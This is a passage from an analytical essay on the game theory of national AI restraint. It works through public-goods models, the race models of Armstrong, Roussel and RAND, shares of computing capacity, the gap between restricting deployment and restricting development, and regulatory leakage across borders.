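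Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, treats the weakest link as the extreme form of a "weaker-link" good. To model cases between a simple sum and the weakest link, Hirshleifer suggested ranking contributions by size and giving the smallest ones more weight. Suppose one country restrains by 2 and four restrain by 10 each. The sum rule gives 42 and the weakest-link rule gives 2. If the lowest contribution counts in full and the others count half, the result is 22, so the four careful countries still add a good deal of safety when the fifth does little. In Cornes's model, weaker-link goods also have just one equilibrium, so the risk of getting stuck at a low common level may be smaller than the pure weakest-link case implies.

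### Best shots and the wait for a volunteer

Only one country needs to develop a safety method if it then publishes it for the others to use. Suppose a method costs 3 to develop and is worth 4 to each of five countries. Any one of them would gain 1 by developing it alone, so no treaty is necessary. But the other four would gain 4 each without paying anything, so each country would rather let another develop it. Anomaly makes the same point about asteroid defence, which countries tend to undersupply because their leaders would prefer that other countries pay for it.

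If the method costs 6 instead of 3, no country will develop it alone, even though it is worth 20 to the five of them together. For this reason, voluntary provision falls further short for best-shot goods than for sum goods, as Hirshleifer found. Sharing the cost would solve the problem, and countries can agree on a research budget more easily than on limits that they all have to obey.

The best-shot label fits the discovery of a safety method better than the protection it provides. A method protects nobody until developers use it, and that use is a sum or weakest-link good. A country may also keep its method to itself because of the safety-capability paradox.

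Restraint resembles a best-shot good only when one country alone can build a dangerous system. That country can then protect everyone without help from others, though it does so by holding the system back rather than by contributing something. This protection lasts only as long as the country's lead.

### Whether one country's restraint is useless

Opponents of national limits on AI often argue that restraint is pointless while other countries carry on. A simple calculation shows when this is true.

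Suppose five countries each have a 2 percent chance (an invented figure) of causing a global disaster with AI in a given year, and the risks are independent, so a disaster in one country doesn't change the chance of one in another. Each country has a 0.98 chance of causing no disaster that year, and the chance that none of the five causes one is 0.98⁵, or about 0.904. The chance of at least one disaster that year is therefore about 9.6 percent.

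| | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All five carry on | 9.6% | 63.6% |
| One reduces its risk to zero | 7.8% | 55.4% |
| All five halve their risk | 4.9% | 39.5% |

One country acting alone removes almost a fifth of the yearly risk, which is about its share. This helps, but the world remains in a lot of danger. Joint action removes much more risk, even though each of the five countries goes only halfway to a complete halt. If the last limits a country adopts are the most expensive, as in the sum model, five half-measures may also cost less per point of risk removed than one country's complete halt.

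One country's restraint can be useless only if one of the assumptions fails, and independence is the most doubtful. If all five countries run the same model and it has a hidden flaw, they may share a single 2 percent risk instead of facing five separate ones. When one country stops using the model, the total risk then stays at 2 percent, because the flaw can still cause a disaster from any of the other four. But if the country that stops is the one whose developer hosts the model for everybody, the risk falls to zero.

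The claim also holds for a pure weakest-link good, such as keeping a dangerous set of weights off the internet after another country has published an equivalent. The calculation assumes that other countries don't react. If the restricted activity moves abroad, or rivals speed up to take advantage, the total falls by less than 1.8 points and could rise. But anyone who says restraint is useless for these reasons needs evidence of how much activity moves and how rivals respond, beyond the fact that other countries continue.

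### Shares of the world's computing capacity

Countries carry different shares of AI risk, and a country with a larger share can remove more of the risk alone. Nobody has measured these shares. The nearest available figure is computing capacity, the stock of specialised chips that train and run AI models. This capacity limits how much AI a country can deploy.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks chips through customs records, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including the chips China makes itself. Less than a fifth is in the rest of the world. The American share is still growing and reached 78 percent of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data. China has about 18 percent of the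 world's AI chips by number, according to the same report, but many of them are less powerful models.

A September 2026 opinion article in The Korea Times, *AI race needs a brake pedal*, instead gave the United States 75 percent, China 15 percent and the European Union about 5 percent. The American and Chinese figures match those in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers*, which date from March 2025 and come from a dataset covering only 10 to 20 percent of the world total. The customs-based estimates are newer and broader, so they are the better guide, though they leave the European share uncertain.

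These figures show where the chips are, but ownership is distributed differently. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies owned over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and all Chinese companies together just over 5 percent. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, into China by then, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 4 percent of the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so including them would raise the Chinese share to around 9 percent.

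Chinese companies also rent computing power in other countries. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the rented share at roughly a fifth of the computing power available to them in November 2026. If Epoch's 10 percent covers only the other four fifths, China's real share is between 12 and 13 percent. For a deployment rule, who controls the chips matters more than where they are. Beijing can tell a Chinese company what to do with chips it rents in Malaysia, and Washington can tell an American company what to do with its data centre there.

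If each country's share of AI risk matched its share of computing capacity, the United States could reduce the risk far more by acting alone than any other country could. Suppose the world's yearly risk is about 10 percent and is divided according to Epoch's capacity shares, which put the United States at 72 percent. Restraint that removed the whole American part would leave a risk of about 3 percent, while restraint that removed China's whole part would leave about 9 percent. But capacity doesn't measure how carefully a country runs its AI. A well-tested system on a million chips may be safer than a poorly tested one on ten thousand, and someone who misuses an open-weight model to plan an attack needs very few chips. The American share of the danger is therefore probably closer to 72 percent for accidents with large fleets of agents than for misuse.

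### Why a large country might act for its own sake

Mancur Olson's argument about privileged groups, from *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), applies most naturally to large countries. Self-interest is enough reason for them to provide a public good, because they would lose more by going without it than by providing it.

If three of the five equal countries in the N-country model merge into one, each unit of restraint is worth 6 to the merged country, compared with 2 to each of the original countries. The merged country can also spread its restraint over an economy three times as large, so c falls to ⅓. Acting alone, it chooses 6 ÷ ⅓ = 18. The two small countries still choose 2 each, so the total is 22, compared with 10 before the merger. The merged country does more because it counts the benefits to all three economies, while three separate governments would each count only their own.

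Everyone gains from this, but not equally. The large country's payoff is 78, or 26 for each of its three parts, which used to get 18 each. Each small country's payoff rises from 18 to 42. The large country is right to go ahead even though the small ones free-ride on it. Total restraint is still less than half of the 50 that would be best for all of them.

Whether the United States is in this position depends on its share of the benefit, which may be small even if its share of the chips gives it most of the power to reduce the risk. It has about 4 percent of the world's people and about a quarter of its economic output. Suppose, as before, that restraint costs a country 6 and produces safety worth 100 to the world. If the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe is proportional to output, the United States gets about 25 and should act alone. If it is proportional to lives, the United States gets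 about 4 and should wait for others.

Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might provide AI safety in the way Olson described, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests and protect their technological lead. They also warn that if these powers act without coordinating, they could intensify the race between them and undo some of the benefit. Olson's argument explains why a large country might provide safety that also benefits others, but it doesn't account for a rival that sees that country's restraint as an opportunity.

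## Restraint between rivals: models of an AI race

When two countries compete to build the same decisive technology, the one that slows down lets its rival free-ride on the added safety and also falls behind. Researchers model this as a race, usually to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking on most tasks, or to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far surpass it. The models mainly cover building AI, so their results need some adjustment before they apply to releasing and using it.

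### Why rivals cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford technical report that became a journal article in 2016, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

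A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the losers get 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

If two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, both cut their safety level s to 0.5. When one team lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point. Because a win only has value if the AI turns out safe, this raises the team's chance of a safe win by s points. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now one point riskier, which lowers its chance of a safe win by half a point. Cutting safety therefore benefits the team as long as s is above 0.5. Once both teams reach that level, each wins half the time, as it would have with full precautions, but half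 of all races end in disaster.

With n teams, the safety level settles at the lower of µ/(e × n) and 1. A larger µ makes the race safer because talent then counts for more than corner-cutting. More enmity (e) or more teams make it more dangerous. If five teams are equally careful, each wins only a fifth of the time, so each has less to lose by making its wins riskier.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for µ = 2 and e = 1:

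| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the 33 percent to 19 percent and the 42 percent to 23 percent. But adding teams doesn't always increase the danger. If µ is high and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

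It isn't obvious how many teams to count in the real AI race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, but most of them put little pressure on the leaders.

### What rivals know about each other

Surprisingly, a race becomes more dangerous when the teams know more about each other's capabilities. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team chooses only as much safety as its lead over the runner-up allows, so two nearly level teams would be safer if they didn't know how close they were. With e = 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of just 0.3, and it takes full precautions only if its lead is at least 1.

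Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that this result depends on the highest score always winning. Their model of two states adds luck, and a number called decisiveness determines how reliably the better performer wins. At a decisiveness of 6, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65 percent of the time, and at 10 it wins 73 percent.

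More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety improves a state's odds of winning by more. Public information about capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is high, above 6 in the plotted case. Below that level, openness is safer because states that learn they are far apart compete less hard, and states that are close together gain too little from cutting corners to make it worthwhile.

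The paper illustrates this with Cold War cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production without showing what he had, and the US Air Force privately concluded that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans rushed to catch up, and by 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had 4. By contrast, the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 showed everybody that the two countries were close. The United States put speed first and launched its own satellite four months later. These examples fit the theory but don't test it very well, because the missile build-up was largely a contest over numbers, whereas the danger in the model is an accident with a new technology.

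### A model in which countries can pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a country would stop racing towards ASI out of pure self-interest. Their paper is a preprint that hasn't been through peer review, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model has two countries, a leader and a follower, and each chooses once whether to race or pause. Five quantities determine what they do:

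- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A country that wins safely gets 1, and a country that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − W.
- The cost of lost control, C, is how bad an uncontrolled ASI would be for each country, compared with the 1 it would get from a safe win. It can be greater than 1.
- Uncertainty, σ, is the amount of luck in the race. It is the inverse of decisiveness, so σ = 0.1 means a decisiveness of 10.
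- The safety level, s, is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. If a racing country wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its ASI.

If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where exp(x) means the constant 2.718 raised to the power x. Racing against a country that pauses adds 1 − s, or 0.15, to the racer's relative capability. A country's expected payoff is

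P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C],

where s′ is the rival's safety level. Only the winner's safety level matters to the outcome, because only the winner builds anything.

To find out when a country pauses, Roussel and colleagues set its payoff from pausing equal to its payoff from racing and solve for C. Write L for the country's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and B for (1 − s)/σ, the speed gained by racing relative to luck. If the rival pauses, the country should pause too when C is at least

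[W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−B)] × L − 1.

If the rival races, the country should pause only when C is at least

[sW/(1 − s)] × [exp(B) − 1] × L − 1.

### Two equal rivals

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with W = 1, so that losing safely is worth nothing. Let σ be 0.1 and let the two countries be level, so that L is one half and B is 1.5. One of them then faces these odds:

| | Its chance of a safe win | Chance of catastrophe |
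|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 0% |
| It races and the rival pauses | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| It pauses and the rival races | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Both race | 42.5% | 15% |

If the rival pauses, racing adds 19.5 percentage points to the country's chance of a safe win and 12.3 points to the chance of catastrophe. Dividing the first number by the second gives the threshold for C, 1.59. Above that value, the extra danger outweighs the extra chance of a safe win, so the country joins the pause.

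Pausing alone is far less attractive. If the rival races, a country that pauses lowers its chance of a safe win by about 24 percentage points, but the chance of catastrophe only falls from 15 to 12.3 percent, because the rival will probably win and its ASI is just as risky as before. Pausing is therefore worthwhile only if C is at least 8.86, meaning the country considers a catastrophe nearly nine times as bad as victory is good.

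A country will pause at a lower C when the race is less decisive or the prize is smaller. At σ = 0.2, it joins a mutual pause if C is at least 0.76 and pauses alone if C is above 2.16. If σ stays at 0.1 but W falls to 0.7, the thresholds are 0.81 for a mutual pause and 5.9 for pausing alone.

### A leader and a follower

Suppose one country is 0.2 ahead. It now wins 88 percent of the time if both race or both pause, and 62 percent of the time if it pauses while the follower races. If the follower races, the leader pauses when C is above 1.35. If the follower pauses, the leader pauses at any value of C, because racing would reduce its chance of a safe win from 88 percent to 82.5 percent.

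The follower has more to gain from cheating. If the leader pauses, the follower can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing, so it joins the pause only if C is above 3.56. If the leader races, the follower pauses only if C is above 16.38. In that case, its own restraint does almost nothing for safety, since the leader was going to win anyway.

| Cost of lost control (C) | Equal rivals | Leader 0.2 ahead |
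|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues name the four situations in this table. In "Preemption", racing is the only stable outcome, however much the countries fear the result. In "Safe Harmony", both countries pause without needing a promise from the other. "Trust" has two stable outcomes, and each country pauses only if it expects the other to. In "Subversion", the leader pauses because it fears the result and is far enough ahead to take the risk, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

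With these settings, the trust situation exists only when the gap is smaller than about 0.13, so confidence-building diplomacy is most useful between close rivals. A larger lead makes it easier for the leader to act alone, but reassurance won't stop a follower that would race even if it were certain the leader had paused. That follower would pause only if it feared the catastrophe more or wanted the prize less.

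### Weaknesses of the pause model

In this model, one country always builds ASI, even if both join the "moratorium", and its prize is as large as if nobody had waited. A real pause would delay new medicines and economic growth. If waiting reduced the value of a safe win by a fifth, the threshold above which equal rivals would join a mutual pause would rise from 1.59 to 2.4. Roussel and colleagues describe σ partly as doubt about whether ASI is possible, but their formula has no outcome in which it is impossible.

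The 15 percent figure is the chance that a racing winner loses control, but it also determines how much speed a country gains by racing. Doubling it to 30 percent therefore also doubles the speed gained, which perversely raises the threshold for pausing alone from 8.86 to about 21. If the risk doubled but the speed gained stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 3. There is no good reason to assume that danger and speed increase together like this, and the answer for a country acting alone depends heavily on that assumption.

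Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys in which AI researchers estimated the chance of very bad outcomes from advanced AI. Those estimates don't separate the risk that racing adds from the risk that would remain after a pause, and the model assumes that a pause removes all of the risk.

The countries also choose only once, so neither can pause for six months, see what the other does and then decide again. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that adding more countries would leave less room for a pause. They also point out that a loser might still build its own ASI, which the model rules out.

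The weakest part of the paper is its claim that a moratorium is becoming more plausible. The claim relies on open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024. One poll found that 61 percent of Americans say AI poses risks to humanity, but public worry doesn't show that leaders consider a catastrophe more than 1.59 times as bad as victory is good.

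### The case for racing

People who want their country to race usually argue from the advantage the winner would gain. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote him as a leading advocate of this view. They also quote Amodei, who called on democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority" two years before he asked the industry to slow down. On this view, if the advantage is that large, coming second is intolerable, and a democracy should make sure that an authoritarian state doesn't get there first.

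Another advocate, Hunter Ash, argues that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent here, because the loser can't build its own superintelligence in retaliation once the winner has used one. "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button," he writes in a passage quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. He also thinks a treaty would be almost impossible to enforce. After the Future of Life Institute called for a ban in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that Alibaba's chief executive had just announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

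Deregulation has similar defenders. At a 2025 summit in Paris, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025).

If these advocates are right, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The first two-country table had the same structure.

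### Prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, worked out when a race to AGI is a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. The country that reaches AGI first gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which stands for the risk of catastrophe. Accelerating against a rival that doesn't raises a country's expected payoff, before subtracting c, by (0.5 − x)(A − B), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than c.

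With A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, the temptation is 0.2 × 60 = 12. Both countries get 70 if neither accelerates. If c is 8, a country gets 74 by accelerating alone, so it will accelerate. If c is 20, it gets only 62 and prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Restraint by both is then stable, but so is acceleration by both, so restraint depends on each country trusting the other to hold back.

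In RAND's model, a country never gains by holding back alone. If its rival accelerates, it suffers c whatever it does, so it may as well compete for the prize. Safety works like a weakest-link good, since one reckless country is enough to endanger everyone. Roussel and colleagues assume that only the winner's caution matters, so a leader in their model can make the world safer by pausing alone. Whether unilateral restraint looks sensible therefore depends partly on how one assumes the danger arises, and neither paper offers evidence for its assumption.

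Katzke and Futerman argue that those who believe the winner of the race would gain a decisive advantage ought to see it as a trust problem. If superintelligence could overcome a country's nuclear deterrent, rivals would have reason to attack the data centres before anyone finished building it. An AI strong enough to defeat a superpower would also be extremely dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have enormous power over their fellow citizens, which would threaten the democracy they meant to protect from authoritarianism.

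These are good reasons to think that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be terrible, but they are less useful for judging how likely one is. Katzke and Futerman take no position on that probability, though they argue that control would be hardest during the sudden leap in ability that a decisive advantage requires. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at one in a thousand could agree with them about the stakes and still want to race.

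Their own example shows how sensitive the choice is to the chance that a rival builds ASI. Suppose American leaders think there is a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build ASI, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't, which they consider as bad as losing control. They build it, because 10 is less than 20. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building it to 5 percent would reverse the decision, even if nobody became more altruistic.

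In a trust problem, a country can be better off holding back even if it isn't certain that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 for each country if both hold back, 1 each if both race, and 2 for a country that races alone while the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should expect to do better by holding back if the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine. That threshold depends on their choice of 10 as the payoff for mutual restraint. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, equal rivals must be about 79 percent confident in each other before they pause when C = 2, but only 20 percent confident when C = 5. Even if the race is a trust problem, the countries may not be able to trust each other enough to hold back, especially if neither government can check what the other is doing.

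The LessWrong post reduces the disagreement to whether the probability of doom is above W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning compared with a world where nobody builds, and D is how bad doom would be. If it is, a country whose rival isn't building should hold back. The threshold is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. One reader objected that leaders might value victory much more than this, since a superintelligence could save them from ageing and death. If winning were as good as doom is bad, the threshold would be 50 percent.

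The advocates of racing and their critics mostly disagree about quantities that nobody has measured, and each side's description of the game is correct for some values of those quantities. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries share one view of the danger, and they conclude that incentives will favour acceleration until there is common knowledge of the global risks. Such knowledge differs from the kind of information that worried Armstrong and colleagues, because a government can publish evidence that a type of AI is hard to control without revealing how close it is to building one.

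Experiments suggest that people don't decide purely by weighing risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option gave faster progress and more money right away, but it added to a risk to the player that was capped at 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The paper concluded that unsafe choices could come from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, as well as a taste for risk. The participants weren't governments, and the risk fell only on the person who took it, but advocates of racing describe the same fear of falling behind.

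### How large is the prize?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that advocates of racing may overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes the other side more likely to race. A payoff table leaves out this second effect because it treats the rival's choice as fixed. If the United States races because it expects China to compete, it could bring about that competition.

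Abiri disputes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the claim that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that doing so would not bring a lasting lead because AI abilities spread quickly, and he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. Katzke and Futerman make the related point that if AI improves gradually, rivals can keep pace and nobody gets a decisive advantage.

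A smaller prize makes a large difference in the pause model. Equal rivals with W below about 0.39 would join a mutual pause even if a catastrophe were no worse than losing outright with W = 1. But quick imitation also weakens the case for one country to hold back alone, since a leader that stops to be careful may be overtaken within months. How long such leads last is an empirical question. A 2 percent gap on tests is also a poor guide to military power if, as Aschenbrenner expects, the important change comes as a sudden jump.

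Abiri also denies that regulation slows innovation much, and says that environmental standards helped to create electric carmakers such as Tesla and BYD. If the same is true of AI, safety rules slow developers only a little, and the race models exaggerate the conflict between safety and speed. However, much of the research he draws on is about environmental rules, such as emissions limits, which a carmaker can often meet with a better design. An AI developer can't comply with an order to wait in that way.

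His last objection is that deregulation makes a country less secure even if it wins the race. He argues that it leaves the public more exposed to disinformation and cyberattacks, and later puts the means to make biological weapons within reach of small groups. This seems to be his strongest argument, because it doesn't depend on how long a lead lasts. Armstrong's and Roussel's models leave out such harms, because in both, harm can occur only once someone finishes the race.

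### From development to deployment

A limit on deployment affects the race indirectly, mainly because companies that can't sell a model have less money to spend on the next one. Abraham and colleagues come closest to modelling this, in a version where the countries choose in rounds and earn something from ordinary AI each round until AGI arrives. In the example with c = 20, restraint by both countries was stable. If AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving each round, restraint stays stable only while accelerating earns a country less than 2 extra per round. If the chance is 5 percent, that threshold falls to about 0.4.

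The further away AGI is, the more current revenue matters, and enough revenue can turn a trust problem back into a prisoner's dilemma. But if rushed releases lead to accidents that scare customers away, the cautious country may earn more. Countries that can see and punish each other's behaviour over many rounds also have a reason to hold back. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, Root (2026) suggests that shared risks that build up on the way to AGI, such as misuse and proliferation, could also create conditions for cooperation.

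Users give developers data as well as money. Millions of people show a company where its AI fails and which tasks they want it to do. A company that holds back its product loses this data, while a rival that stays on the market keeps learning from its users. None of these race models includes that effect. It is probably smaller for a short delay than for a long ban, and a company can replace some of the lost data by paying testers.

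The use of AI inside laboratories matters more. A developer can withhold a model from every customer and still use it to write code and run experiments for its successor. A government that limits only public release therefore gives up less speed than one that pauses development, but leaves part of the danger in place. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to build others does the opposite, slowing research without restricting sales.

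Defence raises the same difficulty, because a rule about commercial release doesn't stop an army from using the model. Such a rule may barely reduce a country's military power, so it gives a rival little reassurance. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty on ASI could work because an ASI project would be distinguishable from ordinary AI, but that arms control for AI in general probably couldn't, since military and civilian uses look almost identical. Their optimism about a ban on building ASI therefore doesn't extend to limits on everyday deployment. A country that withheld AI from its own cyber defenders would also weaken itself directly, and none of the models includes this harm from restraint.

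Deployment also differs from the race models in that the loser's systems can do harm too. Emery-Xu and colleagues modelled a version in which the safety of both countries' systems counts. The danger rose as the loser's share of the responsibility grew, partly because each country relied on the other's precautions, which added free-riding to the rivalry.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model when states deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. In their model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. In such cases a leader could delay release without provoking a reckless response from a country far behind. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of this work, a larger gap between leader and follower increased the risk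 when hostility was high.

The pause model gives a rough idea of how much it could matter whether a country restricts release or development. Suppose that holding back a release slows a country only a third as much as a full pause, but still removes the 15 percent risk from its own system. With equal rivals, the threshold for acting alone falls from 8.86 to 0.84. Many governments that would never act alone to stop building AI might accept a delay in release on those terms. But the lower figure applies only if the danger comes from releasing the system. If it comes from what the developer does with the model in its own data centre, a ban on release slows the country without reducing the risk.

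## How restricted activity moves to other countries

When a country restricts AI, a developer can move its headquarters abroad, and a user can reach a foreign chatbot within minutes. Leakage is the share of restricted activity that reappears in countries without the restriction. The race models leave it out because they assume that a country's developers and users stay there whether it races or holds back.

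A carbon price in one country can push steelmaking into another that has none, and limits on AI deployment can push it abroad in the same way. AI probably moves more easily than steelmaking, because a steelmaker has to build a plant abroad and ship the steel back, while a chatbot's answers cross borders at almost no cost. Moving an AI system can also change how dangerous it is, since the danger depends on who runs it and how carefully, while carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it. AI is harder to move in one respect, because few countries have enough chips to serve millions of users with the most capable models.

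### Channels of leakage

Regulatory arbitrage is a firm's choice of location or legal structure to escape stricter rules. Firms can use it against rules that apply to developers headquartered in a particular place, such as a requirement to get a licence before releasing a model anywhere in the world. A developer may escape such a rule by moving from California to Singapore. Moving doesn't help if the rule applies to everyone who sells in a market, as the EU's AI Act does, unless the developer also stops selling there.

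Users can get around a geographic block on a consumer service with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their internet traffic through another country so that it appears to come from there. A VPN is much less useful for evading a rule that forbids banks to use AI for loan decisions, because an inspector can visit the bank and ask how it makes them.

Restricted uses of open-weight models spread when people copy the models. A government can't approve the users of a downloaded copy one by one, and requiring the developer to screen requests has no effect on that copy, whether it is abroad or in the country that imposed the rule.

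Work can also move while the company stays. A researcher can join a foreign partner's project, and a company can run its model on rented servers in another country. Rules on building and running AI inside the territory don't apply to this work. Faivre and Cen (2026) warn in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a tax on electricity or water could lead AI companies to move their computing to countries with the lowest rates. American export controls keep Chinese companies from buying the best chips, but these companies already rent computing power abroad.

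### When leakage makes restraint harmful

Suppose a country stops an activity that carried one unit of risk, and a share λ of the activity moves abroad, where it is k times as risky. The country has removed 1 unit of risk at home and added λk units elsewhere, so the net safety gain is 1 − λk. If λk is greater than 1, stopping the activity increases total risk.

In a hypothetical example, 200 companies in one country run AI agents that can move money between banks. Each company's agents have a 1 percent chance of causing a serious accident each year, so the country should expect two such accidents a year. The government then bans the agents.

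| | Mild leakage | Severe leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Share that moves abroad (λ) | 30% | 60% |
| Risk abroad compared with home (k) | 1.5 | 2 |
| Companies that move | 60 | 120 |
| Chance of an accident at each | 1.5% | 2% |
| Expected accidents a year | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Net safety gain (1 − λk) | 55% | −20% |

The ban removes more than half of the danger when leakage is mild, but it increases the danger when leakage is severe, even though 80 of the 200 companies give up their agents altogether.

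If an activity is k times as risky abroad as at home, a ban increases total risk once more than 1/k of the activity moves abroad. That share is two thirds when k is 1.5 and a quarter when k is 4. As long as no more activity appears abroad than stopped at home, restraint can backfire only if the activity is more dangerous there. If users switch from one careful provider to another, k stays close to 1, but if they switch from a hosted model with safeguards to a downloaded model without them, k could be much higher.

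λ has to measure the share of the risk that moves, which may be very different from the share of users. Suppose a tenth of a model's users account for half of the danger. If only they switch to a foreign model, 10 percent of the users have moved but 50 percent of the risk has. That pattern is plausible, because a hospital will usually obey a ban and a criminal gang won't.

The formula counts harm to anyone in the world, while a government may care mainly about its own residents. If only a share h of the harm caused by activity abroad reaches them, their gain is 1 − hλk. Suppose that in the case of severe leakage all the original harm fell on residents, but only a quarter of the new harm does. Residents gain 0.7, people abroad lose 0.9, and the world loses 0.2. A government could therefore consider such a ban a success even though it made the world more dangerous. For an engineered pandemic,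 h is close to 1, so the conflict between national and global interests mostly disappears.

### Comply, evade or leave

The law article *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) looks at how companies and governments respond to each other. In a summary for the website ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this as a sequential game. A government decides whether to regulate AI, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the regulator either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. Companies can also leave the market.

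Each choice depends on the next one, as in this example with invented numbers. A firm earns 10 in a country. If it complies with a new rule, it spends 4 and keeps 6. If it leaves, it gets 0. If it evades the rule, it keeps all 10 if the regulator tolerates this, but if the regulator enforces the rule, a fine of 12 leaves it with −2. Enforcement would prevent harm worth 5.

If enforcement costs the regulator 3, the threat to enforce is believable and the firm complies. If it costs 8, perhaps because the evidence is on servers abroad, the firm evades because it knows the regulator will give in. If enforcement costs little but compliance costs the firm 11, the firm leaves the country. A government that expects only evasion may not regulate.

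Suppose another country offers the firm subsidies worth 7 to move there and give up its old market. The firm now prefers moving to complying, although the rule alone wouldn't have driven it out. Lancieri and colleagues point out that companies can play governments off against each other in this way and push them towards rules that suit business. They think the French developer Mistral has partly done this in the EU.

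The summary describes four possible arrangements when many governments regulate at once. Countries may keep separate rules and accept some evasion, which works if compliance is cheap and a company saves little by selling one product everywhere. If the differences become too expensive, governments may harmonise their rules, as competition authorities partly did for large mergers. One large market may set the standard for the others, which is known as the Brussels effect. Finally, each country may insist on full control, so that companies have to build separate products or abandon some markets.

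Countries with different rules face a choice between arbitrage and fragmentation. If they keep a world market, companies can exploit the gaps between national rules, but if each country closes every gap on its own, the market breaks up. Lancieri and colleagues expect "strategic fragmentation", in which governments insist on independence over things like data and computing power but cooperate where they benefit, mostly within blocs of allies.

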